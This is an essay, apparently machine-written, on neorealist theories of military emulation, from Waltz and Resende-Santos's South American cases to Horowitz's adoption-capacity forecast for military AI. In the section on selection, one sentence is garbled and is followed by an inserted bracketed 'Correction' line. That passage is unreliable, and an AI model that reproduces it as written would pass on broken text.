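# Neorealist military emulation theory and the spread of military AI

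## Waltz's claim that competition makes states copy one another

Neorealist military emulation theory is an attempt to explain why the armed forces of rival states come to resemble one another. In 1860 the armies of Europe differed a good deal in how they recruited soldiers and planned campaigns. By 1914 nearly all the continental powers relied on conscripts, large reserves and a permanent planning staff, and much of this came from Prussia. These states had different constitutions and social orders, so the cause probably lay in something they had in common. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the cause was that they competed with one another and none of them could count on anyone else for protection.

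Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for tasks from sorting images to guiding autonomous weapons. If Waltz was right, a use of it that wins a war will tend to spread to the winner's rivals, whatever their governments thought of it beforehand. This would hold even though the technology is new, because Waltz treated new means of fighting, even nuclear weapons, as changes within a system where states must still look after themselves (*Structural Realism after the Cold War*, 2000).

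### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

Earlier realists doubted that anyone could build a theory of international politics. Hans Morgenthau, the best known of them, liked to repeat Pascal's remark that a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed the history of the world, and then ask how anyone could make a system out of that. Waltz tells this story in his 1988 essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* to show where he disagreed with Morgenthau. Waltz's theory, called neorealism or structural realism, explains recurring patterns in world politics by the structure of the international system and leaves out leaders, ideologies and accidents.

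The most important feature of that structure is anarchy, which here means that no authority stands above states to protect them, not that there is chaos. Anarchy leads to self-help, in which each state has to see to its own security because nobody else has the duty to do so. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the book that founded the school, Waltz divided these efforts into external and internal balancing. External balancing means strengthening one's own alliance or weakening the opposing one. Internal balancing means building up one's own economy and forces and finding better strategies, which includes copying a rival's army.

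Waltz named internal balancing but said little else about it, as Dall'Agnol (2024) points out in *Threat, Development and Innovation*, and most later research focused on alliances. That emphasis may have been wrong. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, examined two centuries of great-power behavior and concluded that great powers typically avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. There are exceptions, such as the Franco-Russian alliance of the 1890s, but if the general finding holds, imitation is a large part of how great powers balance.

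### From insecurity to imitation

Waltz assumes that states want at least to survive, because a state that does not survive cannot pursue anything else. He argues that since no one protects states, their safety depends on how strong they are relative to others. A rival's military advance therefore endangers a state even if the state has lost nothing itself and the rival means no harm today. The state must respond, and it could add more troops and guns of the kind it already has, look for allies, invent something better, or adopt whatever gave the rival its advantage.

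Waltz leaves mostly implicit why a state would choose to copy others. Barry Posen (2022), in *Hypotheses on the implications of the Ukraine-Russia war*, argues that innovation is hard and risky, so the easiest way to stay competitive is to adopt a practice that has already worked for somebody else. Bystanders watch other countries' wars closely because they can learn what works without having to fight. Dall'Agnol adds that a state needs a margin of security and spare resources before it can take the risks of inventing, which is why military innovation occurs mainly among great powers.

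This step is plausible but looser than the ones before it. Copying at best brings a state level with its rival, usually after a delay, so a government that expects to lose a contest on its rival's terms may prefer to change the terms. In *State building for future wars*, Taliaferro (2006) holds that vulnerability gives states a reason to emulate the leading powers or to counter their practices with innovations of their own. The pressure Waltz describes is also to keep up with rivals rather than to build strength without limit, because he treats power as a means and holds that states run risks with too much of it as well as too little.

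Waltz took the mechanism from economics. When one firm finds a cheaper way to make its product and lowers its price, its competitors lose customers until they adopt the method or find something as good. Those that do neither eventually close. After a while the surviving firms make the product in much the same way, although no one planned this and no law required it. Competitors face the same choice even if the first firm found its method by luck.

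In Waltz's version, states take the place of firms and security takes the place of profit. The closest parallel is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, and economists can predict less about any one oligopolist's behavior than about that of a small firm in a crowded market. A firm under pressure can specialize and buy the rest from others, but states try to avoid this in military matters because a supplier can cut them off. This difference supports Waltz's claim, because it means that states all end up performing the same basic tasks and comparing themselves on the same scale.

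### Selection and socialization

Waltz describes two processes that make states more alike, selection and socialization, which summaries of his work often merge. In selection, competition rewards the states that do well and weakens or removes those that do badly, whether or not anyone understands why the winners won. In socialization, states that deal with each other regularly come to conform to common practices.

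Waltz's example of socialization is the early Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 expecting revolution to make diplomacy unnecessary, and Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, thought he would issue some proclamations and then close his ministry. By 1922 Soviet delegates were at an international conference in Genoa, behaving much like other diplomats. The Soviets had found that they could not get what they needed from other governments while ignoring diplomatic conventions.

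Military copying belongs with selection, although selection alone does not quite produce it. Suppose three of ten armies have a better way of planning campaigns and conquer the other seven. The surviving armies now look alike, but none has copied another. Copying happens when one of the seven foresees defeat and changes in time. Competition thus produces copying through the threat of selection. Waltz presents his military examples as effects of competition, and only afterwards asks whether socialization occurs as well. Posen similarly separates emulation from socialization. He sees both as products of competition, but treats socialization mainly as a lesson in caution, because states that compete too hard meet resistance and states that hardly compete at all attract threats and demands.

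Waltz adds to the confusion by also writing that competition pushes states toward practices that are both socially acceptable and successful. But researchers can test the distinction by checking which states copy. If socialization drove military copying, even states that nobody threatened would adopt the kind of army a modern country was supposed to have. If competition drives it, states should copy when they are in danger, and safe states should feel free to ignore even a very impressive military model.

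### The Prussian staff system

Waltz's main example allows a rough version of that check. Prussia was the smallest of the five European great powers when it went to war with Austria in 1866. Its army had a general staff, a permanent body of officers selected by examination and trained at a war academy in Berlin. In peacetime these officers worked on maps, railway timetables, war games and mobilization plans. In wartime many joined the field armies as chiefs of staff and advisers, so that commanders far apart worked by a common method. Under Helmuth von Moltke, Prussia beat Austria in about seven weeks. Four years later Prussia and its German allies captured the French emperor at Sedan, less than seven weeks after France declared war.

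According to Waltz, these victories quickly led the major continental powers and Japan to imitate the Prussian staff system, but Britain and the United States did not. He takes this as a sign that the two countries were outside the immediate arena of competition, not as a failure of the theory. Britain was protected by the Channel and its navy, and the United States by an ocean.

The American record supports Waltz better than his one sentence on the subject suggests. In 1875 the US Army sent an officer, Emory Upton, around the world to study foreign armies. He recommended much of the German system, and Congress did little about it. The United States had a model described in English and a competent advocate for it, but seems to have lacked a sense of danger. It created a general staff only in 1903, after winning a badly organized war with Spain. Britain followed between 1904 and 1906, after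 winning an embarrassing war in South Africa.

However, this explanation is circular if the only evidence that a state lies outside the arena is that it did not copy, since no case could then count against it. Waltz gives no independent test for membership. Distance does not work as a test, because Japan was much farther from Prussia than Britain was. A neorealist can answer that exposure to attack matters more. Western warships had recently forced open Japan's ports, and Japan feared Russia and the European empires in Asia, whereas no army was in a position to march on London or Washington. This answer is reasonable and can be checked against other cases, but it requires a measure of threat that Waltz's 1979 book does not contain.

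### Whether selection is strong enough

A more basic difficulty is that states, especially great powers, rarely fail, while firms fail all the time. Waltz himself, comparing countries such as France and Uganda with companies such as Ford and IBM, bet on the countries to be around in a hundred years. When great powers have disappeared, the reason has seldom been a failure to copy. Austria-Hungary, which broke up in 1918, had been among the states that imitated Prussia, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with one of the largest arsenals in history. If having the wrong kind of army hardly ever destroys a state, it is unclear why competition should force states to copy more successful armies.

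Neorealists have two replies. The first is that states that fall behind are usually punished without being destroyed. Waltz himself wrote that states which help themselves less well than others will fail to prosper and will expose themselves to danger. Austria survived 1866 but lost its place in German affairs. France survived 1871 but lost Alsace and much of Lorraine, and paid an indemnity of five billion francs. Losses on that scale are surely enough to make a war ministry take notice. The second reply is that few states may die because they adapt by copying others, much as a town with good fire precautions has few fires.

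The first reply seems to me-too firms as well as to states, and it is the better one, but it changes the mechanism.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "The first reply is the better one, but it changes the mechanism."]

Selection in the strict sense works even if no one understands it, but copying out of fear of losing a province requires officials to notice a defeat, work out its cause and persuade others to act, and they can get any of this wrong. The second reply is harder to test, because it makes the theory compatible with both many and few state deaths. Evidence has to come from the copying itself, so Parent and Rosato's finding matters more here than any count of state deaths.

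Waltz repeatedly said that his theory explains only broad patterns of outcomes and is not a theory of foreign policy, as Lobell, Ripsman and Taliaferro note in *Neoclassical Realism, the State, and Foreign Policy*. Taken strictly, this means that a single state's refusal to copy others cannot refute the theory, but also that the theory cannot predict what a particular state will do next. Waltz defended this limit by pointing out that economists have separate theories of markets and of firms. Neorealists who want to explain individual states' policies add that structure constrains policy more tightly as danger grows. Posen's earlier study of French, British and German doctrine between the world wars, which Dall'Agnol summarizes, suggests the same. In calm periods military organizations largely followed their own habits, while under threat civilian leaders stepped in and doctrine fitted the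 international situation better. Taliaferro, however, argues that states do not always emulate in a timely and uniform way, and that explaining the variation requires looking at how well each state can extract resources from its own society.

### Timing, extent and choice of model

Waltz wrote very little about imitation itself, and Resende-Santos (2007) later extended neorealism to cover when states copy, how much and from whom. On timing, Waltz says only that states copy "quickly". Japan set up its general staff in 1878, twelve years after Prussia's victory over Austria, and Britain took about forty years to set up its own. Michael Horowitz, who studied what adoption requires, found that states copy more slowly than Waltz suggested.

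Waltz's claim also leaves open how much a state will copy. Prussia had a general staff, conscription, trained reserves and good use of railways, and a foreign observer could not easily tell which of these had won the wars. Comparing weapons was confusing too, because the Prussian infantry won with the better rifle in 1866 and with the worse one in 1870. A state might copy the whole system, one part of it, or the part that was easiest to buy.

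Waltz says that contending states imitate the country of greatest capability and ingenuity, but the most capable country need not be the most ingenious. In 1866 Prussia showed the ingenuity, while many soldiers still thought the French army was the best in Europe. Japan was still employing French instructors in 1880 and brought in a Prussian adviser, Jakob Meckel, in 1885.

Wars are harder to interpret while they are still in progress. In June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Posen thought that other states might draw lessons about conscription, civil defense and dependence on foreign components, but he did not list drones. He also warned that observers sometimes misinterpret what they see.

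## Resende-Santos's theory of military emulation and its South American cases

João Resende-Santos extended Waltz's theory in a 1996 article, *Anarchy and the Emulation of Military Systems*, and at greater length in a 2007 book, *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*. His cases are Chile, Argentina and Brazil between about 1870 and 1930. Waltz mostly had great powers in mind, so three smaller states an ocean away from Prussia are a fairly demanding test of the theory.

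### Emulation and its alternatives

For Resende-Santos, military emulation is the systematic and deliberate imitation of another country's military technology, organization or doctrine. He excludes reforms that governments make without a foreign model. Large-scale emulation means restructuring the entire military on a foreign pattern. It takes years or decades, and historians can roughly date its beginning and end. Even large-scale emulation produces a hybrid of the foreign model and the old army, not an exact copy. Svartman (2016) follows Resende-Santos on this point in *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense*, a study of what Brazil's army borrowed from France and later from the United States.

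Besides emulation, a threatened state that relies on its own strength has two options. It can innovate by making radical changes of its own in organization, doctrine and strategy. Or it can take countermeasures by raising more troops, buying more arms and spending more, without changing how the army works. Augusto Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, cites Resende-Santos for the view that countermeasures are the most common response. This is unsurprising, since they don't require the state to disband regiments or retire generals.

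Weaker states seldom choose innovation because they lack the spare resources to risk on it. In the late nineteenth century, many of them also had little industry, so they had to import modern weapons whichever strategy they chose, and the sellers readily sent instructors too. However, *Threat, Development and Innovation*, by Gustavo Dall'Agnol, argues that a middle power such as Brazil can innovate in a particular field, and gives aerospace as an example.

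### Threat and proven effectiveness

In Resende-Santos's theory, emulation begins when a neighbor becomes stronger or more hostile. The threatened government compares the two forces and concludes that expanding its existing military will not be enough and that no ally will make up the difference. It then looks abroad for a military system that has already won wars, and hires foreign officers or sends its own to learn it. If the reform works, the neighbor has a stronger rival and faces the same decision.

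Resende-Santos argues that the timing, pace and scale of military emulation depend on the level of external threat. He expects a state in serious danger to copy early, fast and across the whole army, and a safe state to copy little. States choose which army to copy based on what he calls proven effectiveness, above all victory in a major war. War matters so much because armies have few other public tests. Officials in Santiago could not tell from parades and manuals whether the French or the Prussian system was better, but they could read reports of Prussia's victory over France at Sedan in 1870.

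Waltz's book gave no measure of threat, so Resende-Santos's theory depends heavily on the one he supplies. He starts from Stephen Walt's argument that states respond to a rival's total power, offensive forces, nearness and aggressive intentions. Resende-Santos's own list includes the state's relative military power, the strengths and weaknesses of its geography, and the adversary's offensive capability. He leaves out intentions, which are hard to observe, and adds the availability of allies, presumably because a state with a strong protector has less need to remake its army.

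Gustavo Dall'Agnol would measure threat by relative power alone. He argues that geography and allies affect what kind of response a state makes, but not how threatened it is. His measure would be easier to apply than Resende-Santos's longer list of factors, but it fits the South American cases poorly. Argentina was richer and more populous than Chile, so by total resources it should have felt little threat from Chile, yet in the 1890s it plainly felt some. Resende-Santos himself considers threat very difficult to measure, and a historian who already knows that a state copied a foreign military can usually find at least one factor on his list that was high.

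### Chile

Chile began copying the Prussian army in 1885, when it hired a Prussian artillery officer, Emil Körner. It had just beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific and taken nitrate-rich territory from both. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, describes how Chile adopted the Prussian system wholesale, including its armaments, conscription, officer training and general staff. Körner helped found a war academy in 1886, more German instructors followed in the 1890s, and Chile introduced compulsory service in 1900.

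The historian Andrew Kirkendall, in a review of the book quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (2009), thinks Resende-Santos explains well why Chile remade its army even after a victory. Winning had shown the Chileans how much their forces needed reform, and their conquests made the country less secure because its neighbors became more hostile. Chile took its first steps toward reform before the war was over, when it feared that a war with Argentina was imminent. Nearly everything on Resende-Santos's list was unfavorable to Chile, which had two beaten enemies with a grievance, a third and larger rival, a long, narrow territory and no dependable ally.

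It is less clear whether the copying worked. Resende-Santos calls it successful. *The Grand Illusion*, William Sater and Holger Herwig's history of the German effort to train Chile's army, describes a force that looked Prussian between 1891 and 1924 but was ill-fed, poorly equipped, corrupt and low in morale. Many of the German trainers made things worse by seeking to profit from arms sales and land deals. This evidence counts against Resende-Santos's suggestion, in *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America* (2007), that there is little need to worry about how faithful the copies were because the South Americans hired French and German missions to direct the work. Both judgments of Chile could be right if one concerns organization and the other fighting quality, which has not been tested in a major foreign war since the German training began.

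### Argentina's ten-year delay

Argentina's economy grew by an estimated 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914, and by the 1890s it was among the richest countries in the world. Yet Argentina kept relying on its old army for a decade after Chile began emulating foreign militaries. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, says that the reasons for this delay were not financial. Argentina hired a German mission in 1899 and passed a compulsory service law in 1901.

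If threat determines when states emulate, the explanation should be that Argentina was not yet in enough danger, and there is a decent case for this. The two countries had signed a boundary treaty in 1881, the Andes stood between them, and Chile had to watch a resentful Peru and then, in 1891, fight a civil war. The dispute over the exact border became serious in the 1890s, just as the Chilean reforms were taking hold. In 1896 Argentina's war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that it was no longer possible to improvise armies.

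However, in 1898 the journalist Ernesto Quesada was still accusing Argentina of neglecting a military imbalance that favored Chile. If he was right, Argentina responded late to the danger, which suggests that something inside the country slowed it down. A shortage of money is also hard to rule out entirely, because the average growth rate does not show the crash of 1890, when Argentina's debts nearly ruined Barings Bank in London.

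Argentina's choice of Germany as a model supports the theory better. Kirkendall notes that many Argentines distrusted Germany by this time because of its close ties to Chile, but Argentina hired German advisers anyway. A government that picked its advisers out of friendship or cultural taste would probably have chosen French ones.

### Brazil's French mission

Brazil's army did hire a French mission, but not until 1919. Brazil had sent officers to train in Germany between 1906 and 1912 and approved compulsory service, but the reformers could not get a German mission hired.

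According to Svartman, the mission's first group had twenty officers under General Maurice Gamelin. They began at the staff school, whose course became a condition for promotion to general. The mission also rewrote manuals, helped set up army aviation and a supply corps, and advised on reforming the general staff. The army reorganized its large units to take in reservists from compulsory service. The contract gave France a monopoly on supplying advice, arms and equipment, and Gamelin pressed for orders of aircraft, vehicles, field kitchens and cloth for uniforms.

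Brazil's choice of a French mission is consistent with the theory, even though the theory was built on Prussian victories, because France had just helped to win the First World War and its army had proved effective by 1919. Svartman reports that officers who had trained in Germany now published articles supporting the French mission, as one would expect if they cared about results. The French had also turned to a defensive doctrine, which suited Brazil because it had recently settled its borders by diplomacy.

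Several other factors also favored France. French culture strongly influenced Brazil's civilian elite, which, along with some diplomatic maneuvering, had already helped limit German influence before the war. The Treaty of Versailles then forbade Germany to send military missions abroad. Because this ruled out the main alternative, Brazil's choice of France is weak evidence that France's victory was the deciding factor.

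By the 1880s the French and Prussian models had a good deal in common. Resende-Santos points out that Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon after its defeats of 1806 and that France copied Prussia after 1870. This overlap helps explain why Peru, after losing to Chile, turned for help to France, the loser of 1870, a choice the theory would otherwise struggle to explain. Peru probably got a fair amount of the Prussian system through France, though a strict reading of the theory's criterion of proven effectiveness would still predict that it would choose Germany.

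### Legitimacy and prestige

Sociologists explain the resemblance between armies differently. They argue that organizations such as schools adopt structures that others regard as modern in order to look legitimate, whether or not these structures work better. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell traced this conformity to coercion, imitation and the pressure of norms. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman applied similar ideas to weapons, arguing that states acquire them partly as symbols of modern statehood. Zuo (2010) reviews this literature in *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, an article on elites, institutions and military emulation.

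Theo Farrell applied the argument to the Irish army. The Irish fought their war of independence against Britain from 1919 to 1921 largely with small guerrilla units, then built a regular army on British lines. Yet Britain was the most obvious potential invader, and a small conventional force could not have stopped it, whereas guerrillas had recently caused it a lot of trouble. Farrell argues that Ireland built a regular army because its officers had adopted an international norm about what a proper army looks like.

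Ireland is a difficult case for a theory of copying under threat, because it copied a model that did not suit the threat it faced. A neorealist could reply that the new army's first opponents were Irish, in the civil war of 1922–23, and that Britain would have defended the island against anyone else to protect itself. A state in that position can copy what it likes without endangering its security. This may be right, but it implies that norms decide a good deal when danger is low.

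The South American cases give Resende-Santos better evidence against the view that states copy others for legitimacy or prestige. Chile, which had hostile neighbors on several sides, reformed first, and Argentina followed when Chile became dangerous. If legitimacy had driven the reforms, the three countries should have acted at about the same time, since they followed the same European news. Prestige should also have kept them loyal to the French model, because they had long admired France's army until Prussia beat it. They had already adopted British naval practices, so they seem to have looked for the best performer in each field rather than a single country to admire.

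This evidence doesn't completely separate threat from prestige as explanations, because winning a war also brings prestige. After 1871 a government could want a Prussian army for its results, its reputation or both. *The Grand Illusion* portrays Chile's army as one that copied the model's appearance and neglected the rest, which is also roughly what the sociologists would expect. But corruption could have had the same effect without any concern for legitimacy. On balance, the timing in Chile and Argentina favors threat, while prestige may have had more influence on what they took from the Germans.

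### Domestic politics

Resende-Santos also argues that regime insecurity and domestic politics "cannot provide satisfactory explanations for why states emulate and whom they emulate" (quoted by Gustavo Dall'Agnol). That sentence does not address how quickly states emulate, which his theory has the most trouble explaining in his own cases.

Argentina, Brazil's traditional rival, hired its German mission twenty years before Brazil hired the French. Kirkendall explains the delay almost entirely by domestic factors. Brazilian civilians had long distrusted the military, the national government was weak, and state governments could obstruct compulsory service. Brazil fell behind even though the first two presidents of the republic founded in 1889 were soldiers who knew how inadequate the army was.

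The motives were also partly domestic. Svartman writes that Brazil's reformers hoped a more professional army would keep officers busy with their own work and away from rebellions like that of 1904. If so, they were probably disappointed, since Kirkendall considers weaker civilian authority over the military one long-term result of the changes in the region.

Zuo mainly criticizes Resende-Santos and other realists for tracing everything back to foreign threats and neglecting a state's freedom to decide for itself. In his account, domestic pressure on a regime matters alongside foreign threats, and the speed and extent of copying depend on the strength of the reforming elite and the capacity of the state's institutions. He contrasts Japan after 1868, where reformers controlled the government, with late imperial China, where provincial officials led the effort and conservatives obstructed it.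 The comparison is persuasive because both countries faced the Western empires. But it is hard to measure the strength of reformers without looking at how much they managed to reform.

### Taliaferro's addition of state capacity

Taliaferro's amendment keeps threat as the starting point and adds state power, his term for a state's relative ability to extract and mobilize resources from its society. He traces this ability to institutions, nationalism and ideology, and illustrates his argument with six great powers over three hundred years. The four combinations below follow Augusto Dall'Agnol's summary, which uses the term state capacity.

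| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **High state capacity** | Emulation of a proven model | Innovation |
| **Low state capacity** | Difficulty in emulating | Existing strategy, or countermeasures |

This fits Brazil, which had a reason to copy but a central government too weak to enforce conscription. It also fits late imperial China, which had a large economy but a government that, according to an estimate Zuo cites, never collected more than 4 percent of national output. Because wealth and capacity are different, a rich country can belong in the bottom row.

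The box for innovation is less convincing. Taliaferro seems to reason that a safe and capable state can risk experimenting, but governments developed the tank, radar and the atomic bomb during wars or while preparing for one. Gustavo Dall'Agnol expects the opposite, that capable states innovate more as threat increases. Perhaps a state needs some security to begin an uncertain project and some fear to finish it, but neither author's scheme allows for that.

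### Russia and proven ineffectiveness

Augusto Dall'Agnol uses Taliaferro's framework to ask why Russia's 2008 military reform succeeded when attempts in 1992, 1997 and 2003 had not transformed the armed forces. He adds a condition he calls proven ineffectiveness, an event in which a state's own military performs badly. Resende-Santos had treated bad performance as part of a rise in external threat. Dall'Agnol separates the two because a threat can last for years without leading to reform, and he thinks a visible failure explains the timing of reform.

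He uses an unusual measure of threat: whether another state might become able to destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike. By this measure Russia was safe in the 1990s, and the state was also weak, so the army's disastrous performance in the First Chechen War of 1994–96 led to no large reform. Russia relied on its nuclear arsenal to make up for its conventional forces. Threat rose after December 2001, when the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defenses. The Russian state also regained control over oil revenue and the regions. But there was no new military failure, and Russia copied selectively, developing cheaper weapons meant to keep a stronger enemy at a distance.

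The war with Georgia in August 2008 supplied the missing condition. Russia won in five days but performed poorly, and the government then began what Dall'Agnol calls the country's largest military reform since 1918. He argues that Russia modeled the reform on the American way of war seen in the Gulf, Kosovo and Iraq, which used precision weapons and digital networks linking sensors, commanders and units. Russia at first replaced many divisions with smaller brigades, and it raised the share of modernized equipment from about 16 percent in 2012 to 68.5 percent in 2020. Dreyfus (2020), in *Russian Special Operations Forces*, also finds emulation useful for understanding the reform.

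The explanation is plausible, but three periods in one country cannot show that all three conditions are necessary. Dall'Agnol codes state capacity as high from 2001, although the government was still rebuilding it during those years. That alone may explain why the 2003 reform came too early, without a further condition. Chile also remade its army, but after winning the War of the Pacific. That war could be said to have exposed weaknesses, as the Georgian war did, but few wars expose none, so a condition that requires only exposed weaknesses excludes very little.

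Dall'Agnol uses "success" to mean that Russia carried out the reform, which it largely did. But his article appeared in May 2022, weeks after the reformed army had failed to take Kyiv, with its columns stuck on the roads and its units poorly coordinated.

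## Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory and its forecast for military AI

Russia's performance in Ukraine suggests that copying a foreign military takes more than deciding to do it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already addressed this difficulty in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, he argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build a new means of fighting and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it.

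The theory covers major military innovations, which Horowitz defines as large changes in how leading militaries fight, as distinct from new hardware. An innovation begins to spread at what he calls its demonstration point, when the first user shows other states roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Financial intensity and organizational capital

Financial intensity is what an innovation costs to adopt. Horowitz looks mainly at the price of each unit of hardware and at whether civilian customers share the development cost. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods, whereas stealth aircraft have little civilian use.

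Organizational capital is a military's ability to absorb changes in its tasks, training, promotion and elites. Horowitz uses three indicators of it, which Nikolaj Hoejer (2018) describes in a *Book Review* for a Yale student journal. The first is experimentation, which Horowitz measures from budgets. The second is the breadth of the organization's critical task, meaning how broadly it defines its job in its own documents. The US Marine Corps defines its job more broadly than the US Army does, so it should find change easier. The third is age, counted from the state's most recent change of regime or defeat in a major war. Older organizations tend to have more people whose standing depends on the existing way of fighting and who can block a new one. Because defeat resets an organization's age, this measure would help explain why Prussia reformed after 1806 and France after 1870.

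These indicators are rough. Hoejer objects that an old organization may have survived because it adapts well, and that a researcher without a firm definition can end up inferring organizational capital from the adoption it is supposed to explain. Horowitz saw this danger, and in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) he insists on measuring capacity just before the innovation appears. His method for estimating how much organizational capital an innovation requires seems weaker, because it relies on how much the first user had, which may be far more than later users need.

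### Who adopts and who gains

The more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it should spread and the fewer states should try to adopt it. Expensive innovations help rich and powerful states, but innovations that require major organizational change often hurt them, because successful militaries have the most invested in the old methods. The need for organizational change also gives the first user a longer lead.

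| | High organizational demands | Low organizational demands |
|---|---|---|
| **High financial intensity** | Slowest spread; a rich state that can reorganize gets a long lead (aircraft carriers) | Cost slows the spread; existing great powers gain (nuclear weapons) |
| **Low financial intensity** | Organizational obstacles slow the spread; new and flexible organizations gain (suicide terrorism) | Fastest spread; leads are short and established powers lose some of their advantage |

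Horowitz's fourth case, the battle fleets of the early twentieth century, required moderate spending and moderate organizational change. None of his cases required little of both, so he did not test the theory on the innovations that should be easiest to copy.

Britain introduced the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried to match them for decades and failed. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Hoejer thinks Horowitz defines success too narrowly, since France's *Charles de Gaulle* launches aircraft by catapult much as American carriers do. If the French carrier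 counts as a success, carrier warfare spread somewhat more widely than Horowitz allows.

Nuclear weapons require much less reorganization, because even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. Horowitz argues that cost limited their spread, but would do so less as knowledge of how to build them became more common. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, is an awkward case for this argument. Hoejer cites it as evidence that a state that wants an innovation badly enough will get it. Part of Horowitz's answer is that a government can pay for a nuclear program gradually and still end up with something useful, which is not true of a carrier.

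The all-big-gun dreadnought gave newer naval powers one advantage by making older battleships obsolete. Germany had a smaller old fleet to replace or rebuild than Britain did, which helped it narrow Britain's lead.

In Horowitz's account, a state that cannot adopt an innovation, or decides not to, can develop a counter, ally with others against the leading state, join the leading state's side, or stay neutral. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead. A counter here is a weapon aimed at the innovation, such as a submarine that hunts carriers. Resende-Santos uses "countermeasures" differently, to mean more of what the state already has.

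### The suicide terrorism dispute

Horowitz ran his main statistical test on terrorist groups, which are numerous enough to compare statistically. Suicide bombing is cheap, at around $150 for the materials in one widely cited estimate, but it requires a group to recruit and train people differently. Horowitz therefore expected young groups to adopt it more often than old ones.

He studied 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person between 1968 and 2006. In the simplest test, each additional year of age lowered the odds of adoption by about 6 percent. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adoption was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by the fifteenth year and 15 percent by the twenty-second. Among other groups, it never rose above 7.5 percent, and age made no statistically significant difference. Links between groups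 also mattered. Before the 1998 bombings of two American embassies, Al Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah despite their religious differences.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli disputed these results in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and, after Horowitz replied, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They objected that he had counted every group's age up to 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before. Two groups that each lasted one year would count as twenty-three years old if founded in 1983 and one year old if founded in 2005. In addition, 18 of the 41 adopters appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when suicide bombing was already well known. Horowitz replied that the theory mainly predicts a difference between groups founded before and after 1981, and he reran the test with another measure of age. The Gillis' argument is stronger, because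 a founding date still doesn't separate a group's flexibility from how much suicide bombing it had seen.

They also objected that Horowitz assumed all the groups had an interest in the tactic, so he counted any group that did not adopt it as unable to. They argued that groups adopt it when they have a tactical incentive, because their enemy is too well armed for ordinary attacks to work. They measured how well armed the enemy was by the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in its army. When they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models.

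Horowitz answered that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets, and that a count of tanks is a poor measure of how well anyone guards a police station. Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect, but noted that about 77 percent of suicide attacks struck security or political targets, which usually have guards. Their explanation is plausible, though their measure is not much better than Horowitz's. The dispute removes most of the support this case gave to adoption-capacity theory. Organizational obstacles may still matter in other cases, and the Gillis themselves found that they limit the spread of drone warfare.

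### Motive and means

The Gillis' objection about incentives also applies to states. In emulation theory, threat gives a state a motive to copy, while adoption-capacity theory addresses whether it has the means. Horowitz does not deny that threats matter, but he argues that they can at best predict which states will try to adopt an innovation, not which will succeed. He also warns of circularity, since researchers are tempted to infer threats from adoption, but Hoejer makes the same complaint about Horowitz's organizational capital.

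A theory based only on means also cannot easily explain why some states that could adopt an innovation don't. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons program after the United States extended its protection, even though it had not become poorer or less well organized. Taliaferro's theory includes both motive and means, but its concept of state capacity is about raising resources, whereas Horowitz is more concerned with what happens inside the military once it has the money.

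Chile is a difficult case for Horowitz's age measure. It had not lost a major war or, by most accounts, changed its regime since the 1830s, so by that measure its army should have resisted change in 1885. Argentina, which became a unified state only in the early 1860s, should have been more open to reform. Yet Chile reformed first and more thoroughly, which suggests that a strong enough motive can lead even an old organization to change.

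### Two scenarios for AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies the theory to AI. He compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that have many uses and improve many other technologies. He therefore calls AI an enabler rather than a weapon, and argues that it may make several military innovations possible but is not one itself. In 2018 he thought no military had yet used AI in a way that amounted to a military innovation, and that its use in war was less developed than that of the first tanks in the First World War.

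Horowitz considers copying far more complicated than Waltz suggested, because having a technology is only the start of adopting an innovation. In the mid-nineteenth century, all the countries of Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together.

AI's cost is hard to judge in Horowitz's terms. An autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a distant pilot controls, would differ from the existing one only in its software. Software is cheap to copy, but training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing power. Running it takes much less. Horowitz therefore offers two scenarios instead of a single forecast.

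In one scenario, military AI stays close to commercial AI and spreads fast. Companies in many countries have reasons to copy each other's products, and some developers publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow closely. No military would then keep a technical lead for long. Countries might compete by building more machines or by finding better ways to use the same technology. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had the better plan for combining them.

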